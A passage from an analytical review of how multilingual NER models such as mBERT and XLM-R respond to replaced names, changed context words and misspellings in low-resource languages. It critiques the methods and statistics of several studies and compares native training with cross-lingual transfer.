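Few low-resource languages have the tools for this pipeline. Even Wikidata can be an unreliable source of new names. For example, most Wikidata names in Asturian are identical to the English ones, so a researcher who didn't check the replacements against the training file could replace one shared name with another.

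A large language model could write the sentences without a linker or a name list. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) tried this with Llama 3 to make extra training text. In Shahmukhi, the model did not preserve the entity types, so the labels no longer matched the names. Newer models are much stronger and may do better, but their fluency in English is little evidence that they write Shahmukhi or Sicilian well.

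### Substitutes that look alike but mean something else

Manafi, a native speaker of Persian (Farsi), went through the words that had similar vectors in the two encoders. Many of them rhymed or shared pieces. *Mârk* ("brand") was close to *mârd* ("evil"), and *sard* ("story") to *sardard* ("headache"). Manafi and Krishnaswamy conclude that subword pieces have too much influence on these vectors, in Persian and perhaps in other low-resource languages.

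The way the procedure makes the vectors probably contributes. An encoder's vectors are useful largely because they reflect the surrounding words. When a word is fed in alone, the encoder has little to use except the word's pieces. The opening marker's vector is also an odd choice for representing a word's meaning. mBERT's pretraining used that vector to help predict whether one passage followed another, and XLM-R's pretraining had no such task.

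The results are mixed even in English, which has far more pretraining text. Manafi and Krishnaswamy give these substitutes as illustrations:

| Original word | Substitute from mBERT | Substitute from XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| journalist | lawyer | activist |
| population | parted | people |
| defeated | won | defeating |
| place | event | there |
| hijackers | triumphs | males |

The substitutes *lawyer* and *activist* would fit most sentences about a journalist, but *parted* cannot replace *population*, and *won* turns a defeat into a victory. Manafi and Krishnaswamy cite the replacement of *hijackers* with *males* as an example of bias entering the test set. Because the procedure picks one substitute per word, each bad choice recurs wherever the original word appears.

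The researchers considered using WordNet, a hand-made database that groups words by meaning, but no version exists for Aragonese, and the versions for some other languages are small. WordNet also groups synonyms, but a good substitute doesn't have to be a synonym. For example, "I see my sister that day" can sensibly be changed to "I see my mother that day", although "sister" and "mother" are not synonyms.

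An easier fix would be to average each word's vectors over several real sentences that contain it, and to accept only candidates with the same part of speech where a tagger exists. A speaker of the language could then check the most frequent pairs. Because each pair applies throughout the file, correcting the top hundred could fix a large share of the altered sentences.

### Replacement names that are too short

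Replacing place names often made the task easier. For models fine-tuned on Italian and tested on Sicilian, it raised mBERT's F1 from 63.7 to 80.2 and XLM-R's from 60.8 to 74.0. Across the 13 pairs, it raised average transfer F1 by 2.15 points for mBERT and 3.42 for XLM-R.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy suggest that shorter names are one reason for the gain. Many place names in the test sets have three to six words, while the Wiktionary replacements mostly have two, and the start and end of a short name are easier to find. If a model labels each word of a name correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of a five-word name right 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and all of a two-word name right 81% of the time (0.9²). The gain would be smaller if the scoring gives credit for individual words, as theirs appears to, but shorter names would still leave fewer boundaries to get wrong.

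They also describe the rises as cases where transfer makes a model more robust. That interpretation is hard to accept if the new names are easier. A model that scores 16.5 points higher on altered text has probably been given a different task, and its score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar names of the original length.

Length may not be the whole explanation. Places with a Wiktionary entry are likely to be well known, so the source language's training data may contain more of them than of the places they replaced. The native Sicilian mBERT model lost 4.8 points on the same kind of replacement, so the new names were not easier for every model. Perhaps the Sicilian model had learned how WikiANN labels long Sicilian place names, and the Italian-trained model had not. Replacing place names with others of the same length, some from the training data and some not, would help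 separate these explanations.

The averages also depend heavily on Sicilian. Without it, the mean rise would be about 1 point for mBERT and 2.6 for XLM-R. With Sicilian included, the average rise is statistically significant for XLM-R (p = 0.025) but not for mBERT (p = 0.21). Still, F1 rose in eight of the 13 pairs with mBERT and eleven with XLM-R, so the problem is not confined to one small test set.

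### Case endings, mutations and gender

Srinivasan and Vajjala write that replacing an entity with another of the same type leaves the sentence's grammar unchanged. This is nearly true of English, but much less true of languages in which names change form depending on their role in the sentence, or other words change to agree with them.

In Slovak, "in Bratislava" is *v Bratislave*. If a program replaces the city with *Košice* from a list of dictionary forms, it writes *v Košice* instead of the correct *v Košiciach*. The label is still correct, but the new sentence has a grammatical error that the original did not. If F1 falls, the wrong ending may have contributed as much as the new name.

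In Breton, many words change their first consonant after certain other words, and articles change with the sound that follows. In the published example, *An Bolz-enor Pariz* has the wrong article, because the definite article is *an* before a vowel or a consonant such as *t*, but *ar* before *b*. "A castle" should be *ur c'hastell*, not *un kastell*. These errors are small, but they are next to the changed words, where a model is most likely to use them.

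Inflection also interferes with the search for shared entities. After the Breton word for "to", *Brest* becomes *Vrest*. A program that compares exact spellings will treat *Vrest* as a place unique to the Breton file, leave it unchanged, and possibly use it to replace *Brest*. Grammatical cases cause the same problem in Russian. *Learning Nested Named Entity Recognition from Flat Annotations* (2026) handles it by reducing each word of a name to its dictionary form before looking for matches. Shared-entity replacement could do the same in languages that have a tool for this step. It would find more shared names, but someone would still have to put each replacement into the right form.

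Because of gender agreement, changing one word can require changes to others in the sentence. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) gives the Spanish sentence *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto* ("The German engineer is very skilled"). If the engineer becomes a woman, the article and both adjectives must also change: *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta*. Replacing given names causes the same problem when the list of replacements mixes men's and women's names. The Catalan *La Maria està cansada* ("Maria is tired") becomes *La Jordi està cansada*, with a man's name between a feminine article and a feminine adjective.

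Better-matched names would prevent many of these errors. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) describes a system that replaces names to protect privacy. It finds Wikidata entries related to the original name, then keeps only people of the same gender and language of origin, organisations in a similar industry and country, and places of a similar type and country. A scraped list rarely records all these details, but a speaker of the language can mark a few hundred given names by gender in an afternoon.

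Generating sentences from templates avoids the problem. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) introduces M2C, a framework for 12 languages whose templates contain placeholders for grammatical features, so the words in each generated sentence can agree. Its tests consist of a context, a question and an answer, so an NER version would need new templates with entity labels. Someone who knows the language has to write them, and the generated sentences will be less varied than real text. Templates are probably most useful for a small second test set, to check whether a drop in performance persists when the grammar is correct.

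### Labels that no longer hold

Replacing an entity with another of the same type can still produce an odd sentence. In one of Srinivasan and Vajjala's shuffled examples, a spokesman speaks to *Watford* instead of *Reuters*. The data labels both as organisations, but Watford is also an English town, and a reader who does not think of the football club might well label it a place. Srinivasan and Vajjala suspect that this kind of ambiguity partly explains why organisations were affected most in their English error analysis.

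Changes to the context can have the same effect. When Srinivasan and Vajjala replaced *closes* with *begins* in a sentence saying that Indianapolis closes with games at Kansas City and Cincinnati, the model switched its label for *Indianapolis* from place to organisation. As with *Syria* in the match report, the name stands for a team, so the switch is arguably a correction. They accept that the original label is ambiguous but argue that such a small change should not alter the prediction. They are right that the switch shows the model is unstable, but it does not show that the new prediction is worse, although F1 will count it as an error if the label in the test file is place.

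Das and Paik also replaced names with names of a different type. If *London* replaces *Alice* in "Alice laughed", it is unclear whether the correct label is person or place. They describe the context as misleading the model, which suggests that the name's own type is correct. Yet they attribute the drops to models labelling *London* as a place from memory and ignoring the context, which suggests the opposite. Anyone using this method should decide which type counts as correct before scoring. Replacing names within a type is safer when the correct label must stay known.

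In section-title prediction, the label depends on the whole passage. If the Welsh passage titled "logo" loses that word and several related ones, it may no longer be about a logo, so a model that then chooses another title is not necessarily wrong.

### Checks before scoring

Length is the easiest property to control. The program can group the replacement names by word count and draw only from those that match the original. If no name of that length is available, leaving the entity unchanged and recording the omission is better than using a shorter name. Matching the number of subword pieces is stricter, but mBERT and XLM-R split words differently, so a name that matches for one may not match for the other. Word count is therefore the better choice for a test file shared by both models.

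The program should also log the share of entities it changed, the share of other words it changed, and the share of sentences with at least one change. Suppose F1 falls by 8 points in a language where the program replaced 40% of the entities, and by 4 points in one where it replaced 10%. The first drop is larger overall, but the second is twice as large per replaced entity. Measuring recall separately on changed and unchanged entities would show this more directly, and would also show whether replacing one name affected the labels of others in the same sentence.

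A random-replacement control tests whether F1 falls because the test set loses overlap with the training data. For shared-entity replacement, the program would pick an equal number of unshared entities and swap them for other unshared entities of the same type and length. If F1 falls just as far, swapping alone can explain the drop. The control for shared-context replacement works the same way with ordinary words.

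Manafi and Krishnaswamy ran a different control on section titles only. They changed the same shared words but chose the substitutes at random instead of by cosine similarity. This tests whether a similar substitute does less harm than an arbitrary one, but it cannot show whether changing shared words does more harm than changing unshared ones. Either control needs several random seeds, because the result from a single draw may be unrepresentative.

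None of these checks shows whether a sentence is still good Breton or Sicilian. Srinivasan and Vajjala say they had no automatic way to ensure correct grammar, but they expect the errors to matter little because the original datasets also contain ungrammatical text. But errors that the procedure adds appear only in the altered file and can lower its score, whereas the original errors are present before and after the change and so do not by themselves create a drop. Srinivasan and Vajjala suggest having people select which altered examples to keep.

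*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) gives an idea of how many replacements might fail. Of 140 replacements in 35 languages, 97 passed review when the new name was chosen at random from those of the same language and type, 107 when the program looked for a name from a similar sentence, and between 58 and 63 when a small model invented one. So nearly a third of the random names were unsuitable despite being the right type, and searching by context helped only a little.

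In a practical version for a low-resource language, two speakers would rate about 200 altered sentences, mixed in random order with unaltered ones. For each sentence, they would say whether the marked label is correct and whether the sentence could appear in ordinary text. These should be separate questions because *v Košice* has the right label in an unnatural sentence, while *told Watford* is grammatical but has a doubtful label. The unaltered sentences show how often the speakers would reject WikiANN's own text. If they reject 30% of the 200 altered sentences, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to decide whether the generator needs repair. If two speakers can rate the whole test set, the researcher can report the drop both for all sentences and for only those that both speakers accepted.

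## What changed names and contexts do to named-entity recognition

The natively trained models of Manafi and Krishnaswamy start from high scores. Across the 13 target languages, mBERT averages an F1 of 92.5 on the original WikiANN test sets and XLM-R averages 90.6. These are the average drops, in points, for each kind of replacement:

| Replacement | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Given names | 1.00 | 0.80 |
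| Place names | 3.65 | 2.33 |
| Shared entities | 9.66 | 10.46 |
| Shared context | 7.07 | 6.73 |
| Combined | 16.71 | 17.62 |

All ten drops are statistically significant at the 5% level. After combined replacement, mBERT averages about 76 and XLM-R about 73.

### Names from a list, and names missing from the training data

Replacing given names lowers overall F1 only slightly, partly because the surname stays and partly because overall F1 is a macro-average over three entity types, which gives persons a third of the weight. If only the person score falls, a 3-point fall lowers the average by 1 point. Manafi and Krishnaswamy report that overall F1 moved by 0 to 4 points, while F1 for persons alone moved by 1 to 13. The second range is more relevant to someone who mainly wants to find people in a text. Breton has the largest overall drop, at 4.4 points for mBERT and 3.3 for XLM-R, and no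 other language loses more than 2.3.

They also write that replacing place names does far less damage than replacing given names, although places make up more of the test data. In their own figures, this holds only for the transfer models, whose average score rises. Native models lose about three times as much from new place names as from new given names. Among native models, scores drop most for Scots, where mBERT falls from 93.4 to 83.2, while Hindi and Occitan scores rise slightly with both encoders.

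Shared-entity replacement lowers native models' scores roughly three to four times as much as place-name replacement. One likely reason is that it replaces names that appear in the training file with names that don't, whereas a place name from Wiktionary may well appear there. But shared-entity replacement also changes persons and organisations, so some of the larger drop comes from changing more of the test set. Running it on places alone would show how much it matters whether a name appears in the training file.

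### The spread behind the averages

The averages cover very different results. The table gives the native scores for mBERT, with XLM-R's combined drop for comparison.

| Language | Original F1 | Shared-entity drop | Shared-context drop | Combined drop | XLM-R combined drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 90.3 | 3.8 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 15.3 |
| Sicilian | 92.9 | 13.1 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Malay | 92.4 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 21.9 | 32.9 |
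| Hindi | 86.7 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Welsh | 92.6 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 17.6 | 23.1 |
| Aragonese | 95.8 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| Scots | 93.4 | 12.4 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 15.2 |
| Asturian | 93.6 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Afrikaans | 92.2 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Breton | 92.8 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Occitan | 95.3 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| Slovak | 92.6 | 6.2 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 14.0 |
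| Catalan | 92.3 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

On the original test, mBERT's scores in Farsi and Catalan are only two points apart. After combined replacement, it scores 56.7 in Farsi and 86.5 in Catalan. A score above 90 on the original test is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will do on the altered one.

Nearly all of the Farsi drop comes from changing the context. The poor Farsi substitutes that Manafi noticed could explain much of this drop. XLM-R loses only 11.2 points from the same procedure, but it was probably tested on different substitutes, so the smaller loss does not show that it is the more robust encoder.

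Farsi also raises the average drop from shared-context replacement. Without it, mBERT's mean drop is 5.2 points. The median drop over all 13 languages is 4.0, compared with 10.7 for shared entities. On these test sets, changing names lowers scores more than changing context in ten of the 13 languages with mBERT and in eleven with XLM-R. Farsi and Sicilian are exceptions with both encoders.

In the native NER results, XLM-R drops less than mBERT under three of the five replacements and more under the other two, and the averages never differ by more than 1.4 points. These results do not really support Manafi and Krishnaswamy's conclusion that mBERT is more robust on average.

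The effects of the two main changes add up to almost exactly their combined effect. For mBERT, the shared-entity and shared-context drops sum to 16.73 points, and the measured combined drop is 16.71. For XLM-R, the sum is 17.19 and the measured drop is 17.62. The two figures are also close in individual languages, never differing by more than four points.

This is a little surprising. If a model relies on context when it does not recognise a name, changing both should do more damage than the sum of the two separate changes. The averages show little sign of that, but they can't rule it out. Other entities may need both clues and fail if either changes, which would pull the combined drop below the sum and offset the extra damage. A researcher could separate the two cases by counting the entities that a model labels correctly after either change alone but wrongly after both.

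### When changing the context costs more

Srinivasan and Vajjala obtained a different ranking in Hindi. They used the first version of MultiCoNER, which draws on Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries and has six entity types, including products and creative works. Its Hindi test set has over 140,000 sentences, so they altered the 800 development sentences instead. They fine-tuned mBERT for Hindi and German and used an existing transformer model for English. These are their micro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

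| Test set | Hindi | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 70 | 81 |
| Entities shuffled | 55 | 58 | 76 |
| New person and place names | 61 | 55 | 79 |
| Up to three context words changed | 52 | 53 | 75 |
| Context changed and entities shuffled | 48 | 50 | 77 |

In Hindi, changing a few context words lowers the score by 10 points, and shuffling every entity lowers it by 7. That 3-point difference on 800 sentences would be weak evidence alone, since the margin of error on each score is probably about that size. But context changes lower scores more than shuffling does in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset across the three languages. The exception is the German model from Flair, a widely used NLP library, which scored 78 after shuffling and 81 after context changes.

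The scores are noisy in other ways. In English, making both changes lowers the score less than making either one alone, which is hard to explain except by chance in the random draws. On a set of English social media posts, where the model scored only 60 before any changes, its score rose on three of the five altered test sets.

Replacing names with new ones from Faker lowered the Hindi model's score by only one point, but four of the six entity types kept their original names, so this doesn't show that the model handles new names well in general. In German, the same replacement lowered the score by 15 points, more than shuffling did.

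Unlike the drops on WikiANN, these are not additive. In German, the separate drops of 12 and 17 points sum to 29, but the combined drop is 20. Many of the same entities probably fail under either change.

### Misspelled names and misspelled context

Misspellings give a third comparison, and names again matter more than other words. *MultiCoNER v2* fine-tuned XLM-R on each language and then misspelled words in the test sentences. Most of the misspellings imitate typing errors, such as skipping a letter, repeating one or hitting a neighbouring key. Others replace letters with similar-looking ones, as a scanner might. Each sentence received only a few misspellings, either all in names or all in other words.

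| Language | Macro-F1, context misspelled | Macro-F1, names misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48 | 42 |
| Spanish | 51 | 42 |
| French | 50 | 45 |
| Italian | 54 | 46 |
| Portuguese | 51 | 42 |
| Swedish | 55 | 44 |
| Ukrainian | 54 | 41 |
| Chinese | 55 | 48 |

On average, the score is about 9 points lower when names are misspelled than when context is. The drop from a clean baseline is harder to measure because, for most of these languages, 30% of the sentences in the ordinary test set already contain misspellings. The ordinary Ukrainian set has none, and XLM-R scores 57 on it. Misspelling the context lowers that score by 3 points, and misspelling names lowers it by 16.

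*SemEval-2023 Task 2* (Fetahu, Kar and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among systems in a competition on the same data. Their performance fell by an average of 11.1% when the errors were in names and 4.3% when they were in the context. It fell least for names of people and most for names of groups. Many of the systems looked up names in Wikipedia or Wikidata, and a typing error can make such a look-up fail. One team matched text against a database of entities by exact spelling, which helped on clean text but not on text with errors.

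The dataset's creators count Farsi and Bangla as low-resource languages but did not test them, or Hindi, with misspellings. Misspellings can be harder for the tokeniser to handle than new names. These results are a reason to expect trouble with misspelled names in low-resource languages, but they do not measure how much.

### Why the rankings disagree

The disagreement is clearest in Hindi. With mBERT, Manafi and Krishnaswamy found a drop of 15.4 points from changing names and 7.7 from changing context, while Srinivasan and Vajjala found drops of 7 from shuffling names and 10 from changing context. Both pairs natively trained mBERT in Hindi, though one used the cased version and the other the uncased, so the reversal must come mostly from the data and from how they changed it.

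Shared-entity replacement should hurt performance more than shuffling names, because it removes names that the model saw in training, while shuffling keeps them in the test set.

Shared-context replacement changes every shared content word but leaves stop words alone, and stop words include some of the best clues to an entity's type. Srinivasan and Vajjala, by contrast, could change any word outside an entity. In one of their German examples, *Oder die Gauck-Behörde?* ("Or the Gauck agency?") becomes *in der Gauck-Behörde?* ("in the Gauck agency?"), and the model switches its label from miscellaneous to location. The switch is understandable because *in* often comes before a place, but shared-context replacement would never have introduced that word. Changing three words at random can therefore do more harm than changing a larger number of nouns and verbs.

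Random changes can also introduce errors into the test, because the language model that fills the gaps may produce a bad sentence or insert a new name that the test file still labels as an ordinary word. These errors can make context look more important than it is. WikiANN has the opposite bias because it includes bare names with no surrounding text, which make context look less important.

The results would be easier to compare if each drop were divided by the number of words changed, but this can't be calculated from the published figures. The overlap percentages apply only to transfer, and the only figure for the Hindi experiment is an upper limit of three context words per sentence.

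Whether names or context matter more depends on which names and context words change, so there is no single answer for a language or a model. A fairer comparison would change equal numbers of name and context words in one Hindi test set, include stop words in only some versions, and use the same kind of F1 average for all scores.

### Missed names, wrong boundaries and wrong types

F1 falls in the same way whether a model misses a name or gives it the wrong label, but the two errors affect users differently. Someone compiling a list of everyone named in a news archive can correct a wrong label by hand, but will never see a name that the model missed.

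Srinivasan and Vajjala give examples of each from German. In *Der kleine Elmir verläßt den Raum* ("Little Elmir leaves the room"), a model finds the name *Elmir* but misses *Treutel* and *Melek* in the same position. When *Stadt Hanau* ("City of Hanau") replaces *Bad Homburg*, the model makes a boundary error, labeling *Stadt* as a location but leaving out *Hanau*. Changing the words around *Korea-Krieg* ("Korean War") changes its label from miscellaneous to location.

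To see how common these errors are, they scored the combined test set in two ways. The strict score requires the right boundaries and the right type, while the span score requires only the boundaries to be right. If only the strict score falls, the model is still finding the names but mislabelling them.

| Data | Strict F1, original | Strict F1, altered | Span F1, original | Span F1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
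| English news | 91 | 82 | 95 | 92 |
| German MultiCoNER | 73 | 61 | 81 | 73 |
| Hindi MultiCoNER | 62 | 48 | 73 | 61 |

In English, the strict score falls by 9 points and the span score by only 3, so most of the added errors are wrong entity types. This pattern is clearest for organisations, whose strict score falls from 89 to 75 while their span score falls only from 94 to 91. In Hindi, the strict score falls by 14 points and the span score by 12, so most of the added errors are failures to find the names or to mark where they begin and end.

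The German figures are less certain, because the main results for the same dataset show a fall from 70 to 50 instead. The English and Hindi figures match the main results.

Capital letters may explain much of the contrast. They mark most names in English news, so a model can find an unfamiliar name from its first letter and then predict its type. The Hindi script has no capitals, and the MultiCoNER text is in lower case, so German loses this cue too. The datasets also differ in their entity types and subject matter, so this remains a guess. Testing a model on the same German sentences with and without capitals would settle the question with little effort. If the guess is right, models are more likely to miss unfamiliar names in Farsi and Hindi than to mislabel them.

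In Hindi, the errors differ by entity type. For persons, the span score falls by 20 points, from 82 to 62, so the model has trouble locating the new names. For places, the strict score falls by 20 points but the span score by only 10, so about half of the loss comes from assigning the wrong type.

Some of these errors are common before any names are replaced. *Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* classifies errors in 200 ordinary Hindi sentences for each kind of model. For encoders, 31% of the errors were missed entities, 18% were wrong types and 12% were boundaries off by one word. These shares are rough because the categories listed in the paper account for only 70% of the encoder errors. A perturbation test should report the same breakdown before and after the change. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether new names cause a new kind of failure or more of the usual ones.

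### Newer and larger models

Newer models may handle these changes better, but recent work on low-resource languages mostly measures accuracy on unaltered text. *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (Ingle, Ghode and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 500 sentences of Marathi, which has over 83 million speakers but little labelled data. MahaBERT, an encoder pretrained on Marathi text, scored highest, with an F1 of 91 after native training. Gemini scored 69, LLaMA-3.3-70B scored 64, and two Gemma 2 models scored 57 and 58.

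The comparison favours the encoder, which had learned the dataset's labelling rules from thousands of examples. The generative models received only instructions. Gemini found 85% of the entity words, but only 61% of the words it labelled were entities. A few examples might have corrected some of these errors. The LLaMA and Gemma models are also well behind the best models now available.

One of the Marathi tests comes closer to a perturbation. Ingle and colleagues joined four unrelated sentences into a single input, leaving every name and the sentence around it intact. MahaBERT's F1 fell from 91 to 88 and Gemini's from 69 to 68, but LLaMA's fell from 64 to 49 and the smaller Gemma model's from 58 to 35. These results show that some models handle longer, mixed input badly. The test doesn't measure how models handle unfamiliar names, because it uses the same names as the original sentences.

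*Generative vs. Encoder Models for Multilingual NER* compares the two kinds of model on Naamapadam, a dataset covering 11 Indian languages, after fine-tuning both. In Hindi, mBERT and XLM-R both score 67.5, and Gemma-2-2B scores 52.0. The best encoder's lead over Gemma ranges from 7.5 points in Telugu to 40.1 in Malayalam. Gemma is slightly ahead only in Assamese, where the test set has just 51 sentences. These scores are again on unaltered text, and a model that scores lower there could still lose less when names change.

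Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tested more directly whether large models recognise names or recall them. They fine-tuned eight open models on English and replaced the label names with arbitrary symbols, such as *A* for organisations and *B* for people. Average F1 changed by no more than 0.17 points. They conclude that the models do not rely on memorised links between entities and labels.

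The test does not fully support that conclusion, because the names themselves stayed the same. A model that has already learned that Reuters is an organisation can learn from the training examples that organisations are now labelled *A*, and it will then label Reuters correctly without using the context. The experiment shows that the models do not depend on the words used for the labels. Replacing Reuters with an unfamiliar organisation would better test whether they depend on familiar names.

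In their error analysis, missed entities made up 45.5% of the errors of BERT-MRC, a strong English encoder model, but only 13.7% of those of LLaMA-3.1-8B. For instance, BERT-MRC missed *Marcello Cuttitta* in "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta", while LLaMA found it. LLaMA's errors were more often wrong types (38.2% against 29.0%) or labels on words that the dataset does not count as entities (25.2% against 11.1%). So a large model may miss fewer unfamiliar names than an encoder does but produce more wrong labels. This evidence comes from English, the language in which large models have had the most text to learn from.

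Researchers have recently run perturbation tests on large models for other tasks. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large models on English sentence-level tasks after changes such as removing every noun or shuffling the words. They argue that robustness to such changes on familiar benchmarks comes from shortcuts in the datasets. Their changes would not work for NER, since removing every noun would remove the names.

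Tests that replace names or context in low-resource languages are hard to find for newer encoders such as mmBERT and for current large models. The experiment would be simple for an encoder, because Manafi and Krishnaswamy have published their code and data, and their procedures would work with any model fine-tuned on WikiANN. A large model that works from a prompt is harder to test because it has no fine-tuning file, and so no list of shared names to replace. Its pretraining data may also include the Wikipedia articles behind both the original names and their substitutes. A researcher would need names that are new to the model, such as invented names of villages and people that a Breton or Sicilian speaker finds believable, and would need to compare them with real names of the same length in the same sentences.

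## Comparing native training with cross-lingual transfer

Models fine-tuned on a related language lose far fewer points when names and context change than models trained in the target language itself. Under combined replacement, the transfer models of Manafi and Krishnaswamy lost an average of 4.36 points of F1 with mBERT and 4.26 with XLM-R, while their native models lost 16.71 and 17.62. These are mBERT's scores for each pair, in order of the original transfer score:

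| Source–target pair | Transfer F1, original | Transfer F1, altered | Transfer drop | Native drop | Native F1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Asturian | 90.4 | 84.6 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 79.7 |
| Spanish–Aragonese | 88.0 | 77.5 | 10.5 | 16.7 | 79.1 |
| Spanish–Catalan | 85.1 | 84.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 86.5 |
| French–Occitan | 83.9 | 83.4 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 83.9 |
| Czech–Slovak | 82.9 | 77.9 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 85.0 |
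| Dutch–Afrikaans | 81.2 | 78.6 | 2.6 | 13.7 | 78.5 |
| English–Scots | 78.3 | 71.7 | 6.6 | 14.2 | 79.2 |
| French–Breton | 74.3 | 72.8 | 1.5 | 12.9 | 79.9 |
| Indonesian–Malay | 68.7 | 64.8 | 3.9 | 21.9 | 70.5 |
| Arabic–Hindi | 67.2 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| Italian–Sicilian | 63.7 | 45.4 | 18.3 | 28.0 | 64.9 |
| English–Welsh | 62.5 | 61.6 | 0.9 | 17.6 | 75.0 |
| Arabic–Farsi | 45.0 | 44.9 | 0.1 | 33.6 | 56.7 |
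| Average | 74.7 | 70.3 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 75.8 |

The native drop is larger in all 13 pairs, by an average of 12.3 points. A paired t-test on the 13 differences gives t = 5.45, which would be very unlikely if both kinds of training produced equal drops. With XLM-R, the native drop is also larger in every pair, by an average of 13.4 points (t = 6.7).

Native models usually score higher than transfer models after combined replacement, even though transfer models' scores drop less. With mBERT, native models average 75.8 and transfer models 70.3, and the native model scores higher in ten of the 13 pairs. Transfer has a clear lead only in Asturian, since its leads in Hindi and Afrikaans are half a point or less. With XLM-R, native models average 73.0 and transfer models 66.1, and the native model again leads in ten pairs. Transfer leads by more than 6 points in both Malay and Aragonese. Transfer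 does not lead by more than a point with both encoders in any language.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy highlight the three Spanish pairs, comparing the native model's score on altered text with the transfer model's score on the original text. By that comparison, combined replacement brings the native model down to about the level of the transfer model, or below it for Aragonese and Asturian. When both models are tested on altered text, the native Aragonese mBERT model is still ahead, by 79.1 to 77.5. Manafi and Krishnaswamy also say that transfer scores roughly 1 to 30 points lower than native training on the original tests, but the gap for Farsi is 45 points.

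### Where transfer models lose points

The average drops with transfer are small for every kind of replacement, and negative for place names, where scores rise:

| Replacement | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Given names | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Place names | −2.15 | −3.42 |
| Shared entities | 2.72 | 2.52 |
| Shared context | 1.80 | 1.69 |
| Combined | 4.36 | 4.26 |

Nearly all of the drop in scores from shared-context replacement comes from two languages. Sicilian loses 14.2 points with mBERT and 10.4 with XLM-R, and Aragonese loses 7.3 and 10.8. Over the other 11 languages, the average drop is 0.2 points with mBERT and 0.1 with XLM-R. Manafi and Krishnaswamy note the two exceptions but don't explain them. These two test sets may contain many near-identical sentences, in which case one bad substitute could have affected all of them. Reading the most frequent substitutions in both sets would show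 whether this happened.

In the other 11 languages, the averages are very close to zero, so either the transfer models barely use the words around a name or the procedure changed very few of those words.

### Do transfer models have stronger representations?

Manafi and Krishnaswamy suggest that transfer models may be more robust because they use stronger representations from the source language. This is reasonable because a source language usually has more labelled text. A model trained on it might therefore learn more general signs of a name, such as typical positions in a sentence, and depend less on individual names.

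The native models were also exposed to the source language. A Breton model and a French model both start from the same mBERT, which was pretrained on French Wikipedia, and differ only in their fine-tuning data. Any extra strength from transfer would have to come from the French labels, and it should probably also help on unaltered Breton text. Yet transfer scores lower than native training on the original test in all 13 pairs.

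The smallest drops also don't fit this explanation. Arabic-trained mBERT loses nothing in Hindi and only 0.1 points in Farsi. But its original Farsi score is 45.0, the lowest of any mBERT model in the study, so Arabic doesn't seem to have supplied strong representations there.

Given-name replacement is a rough check because the new names come from a Wiktionary list and do not depend on the training data. Native and transfer models should therefore be tested on the same altered sentences, apart from random draws. With mBERT, native models lose 1.00 points and transfer models lose 0.92. The native drop is larger in seven pairs, smaller in three and equal in three, so transfer has almost no advantage. With XLM-R, native models lose 0.80 points and transfer models lose 0.34, a difference of less than half a point. These changes are mild, so the test could miss an advantage that only appears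 when whole names change. Place-name replacement also uses a list, and transfer does better there, but the shorter replacement names make that result hard to interpret.

Manafi and Krishnaswamy's second explanation is that a transfer model may not recognise a name as an entity in Occitan or Catalan, and may instead be relying on names it knows from French or Spanish text. If so, replacing those names should lower the model's score. But shared-entity replacement lowers mBERT's score by only 0.4 points in Occitan and 1.1 in Catalan, two of the smallest drops among the pairs with a common script. The explanation fits Scots better, where the drop is 7.3 points.

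### Different files for the two settings

The native and transfer models do not seem to have been tested on the same altered data, because shared-entity and shared-context replacement change only the entities or context words that also appear in each model's own training file. When discussing section titles, Manafi confirms that overlap in the native setting is counted between a language's own training and test files.

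The effect is clearest in Hindi. Shared-entity replacement lowers the native mBERT score by 15.4 points and the native XLM-R score by 10.9, but leaves both transfer scores unchanged. In their conference slides, Manafi and Krishnaswamy write that Arabic and Hindi have little token overlap "and consequently very minor changes". If the program changed almost nothing in the file, an unchanged score is weak evidence of robustness.

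The Farsi result is stranger. Its published entity overlap with Arabic is about 20%, yet shared-entity replacement doesn't change the transfer score, which stays at exactly 45.0 with mBERT and 43.6 with XLM-R. If the program had replaced a fifth of the entities, the score would almost certainly have changed by at least a tenth of a point with one of the encoders. The program probably replaced far fewer entities than the overlap figure suggests. Counting the changed words in each file with the study's public code could settle this quickly.

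A simple model shows how much unequal replacement could matter. Let *s* be the share of test entities that occur in the training data, *a* the share of those that a model labels correctly, and *b* the share it labels correctly among entities it has not seen. Before replacement, its score is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

and after every familiar entity has been replaced with an unfamiliar one, its score is *b*. The drop is the difference:

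drop = *s*(*a* − *b*)

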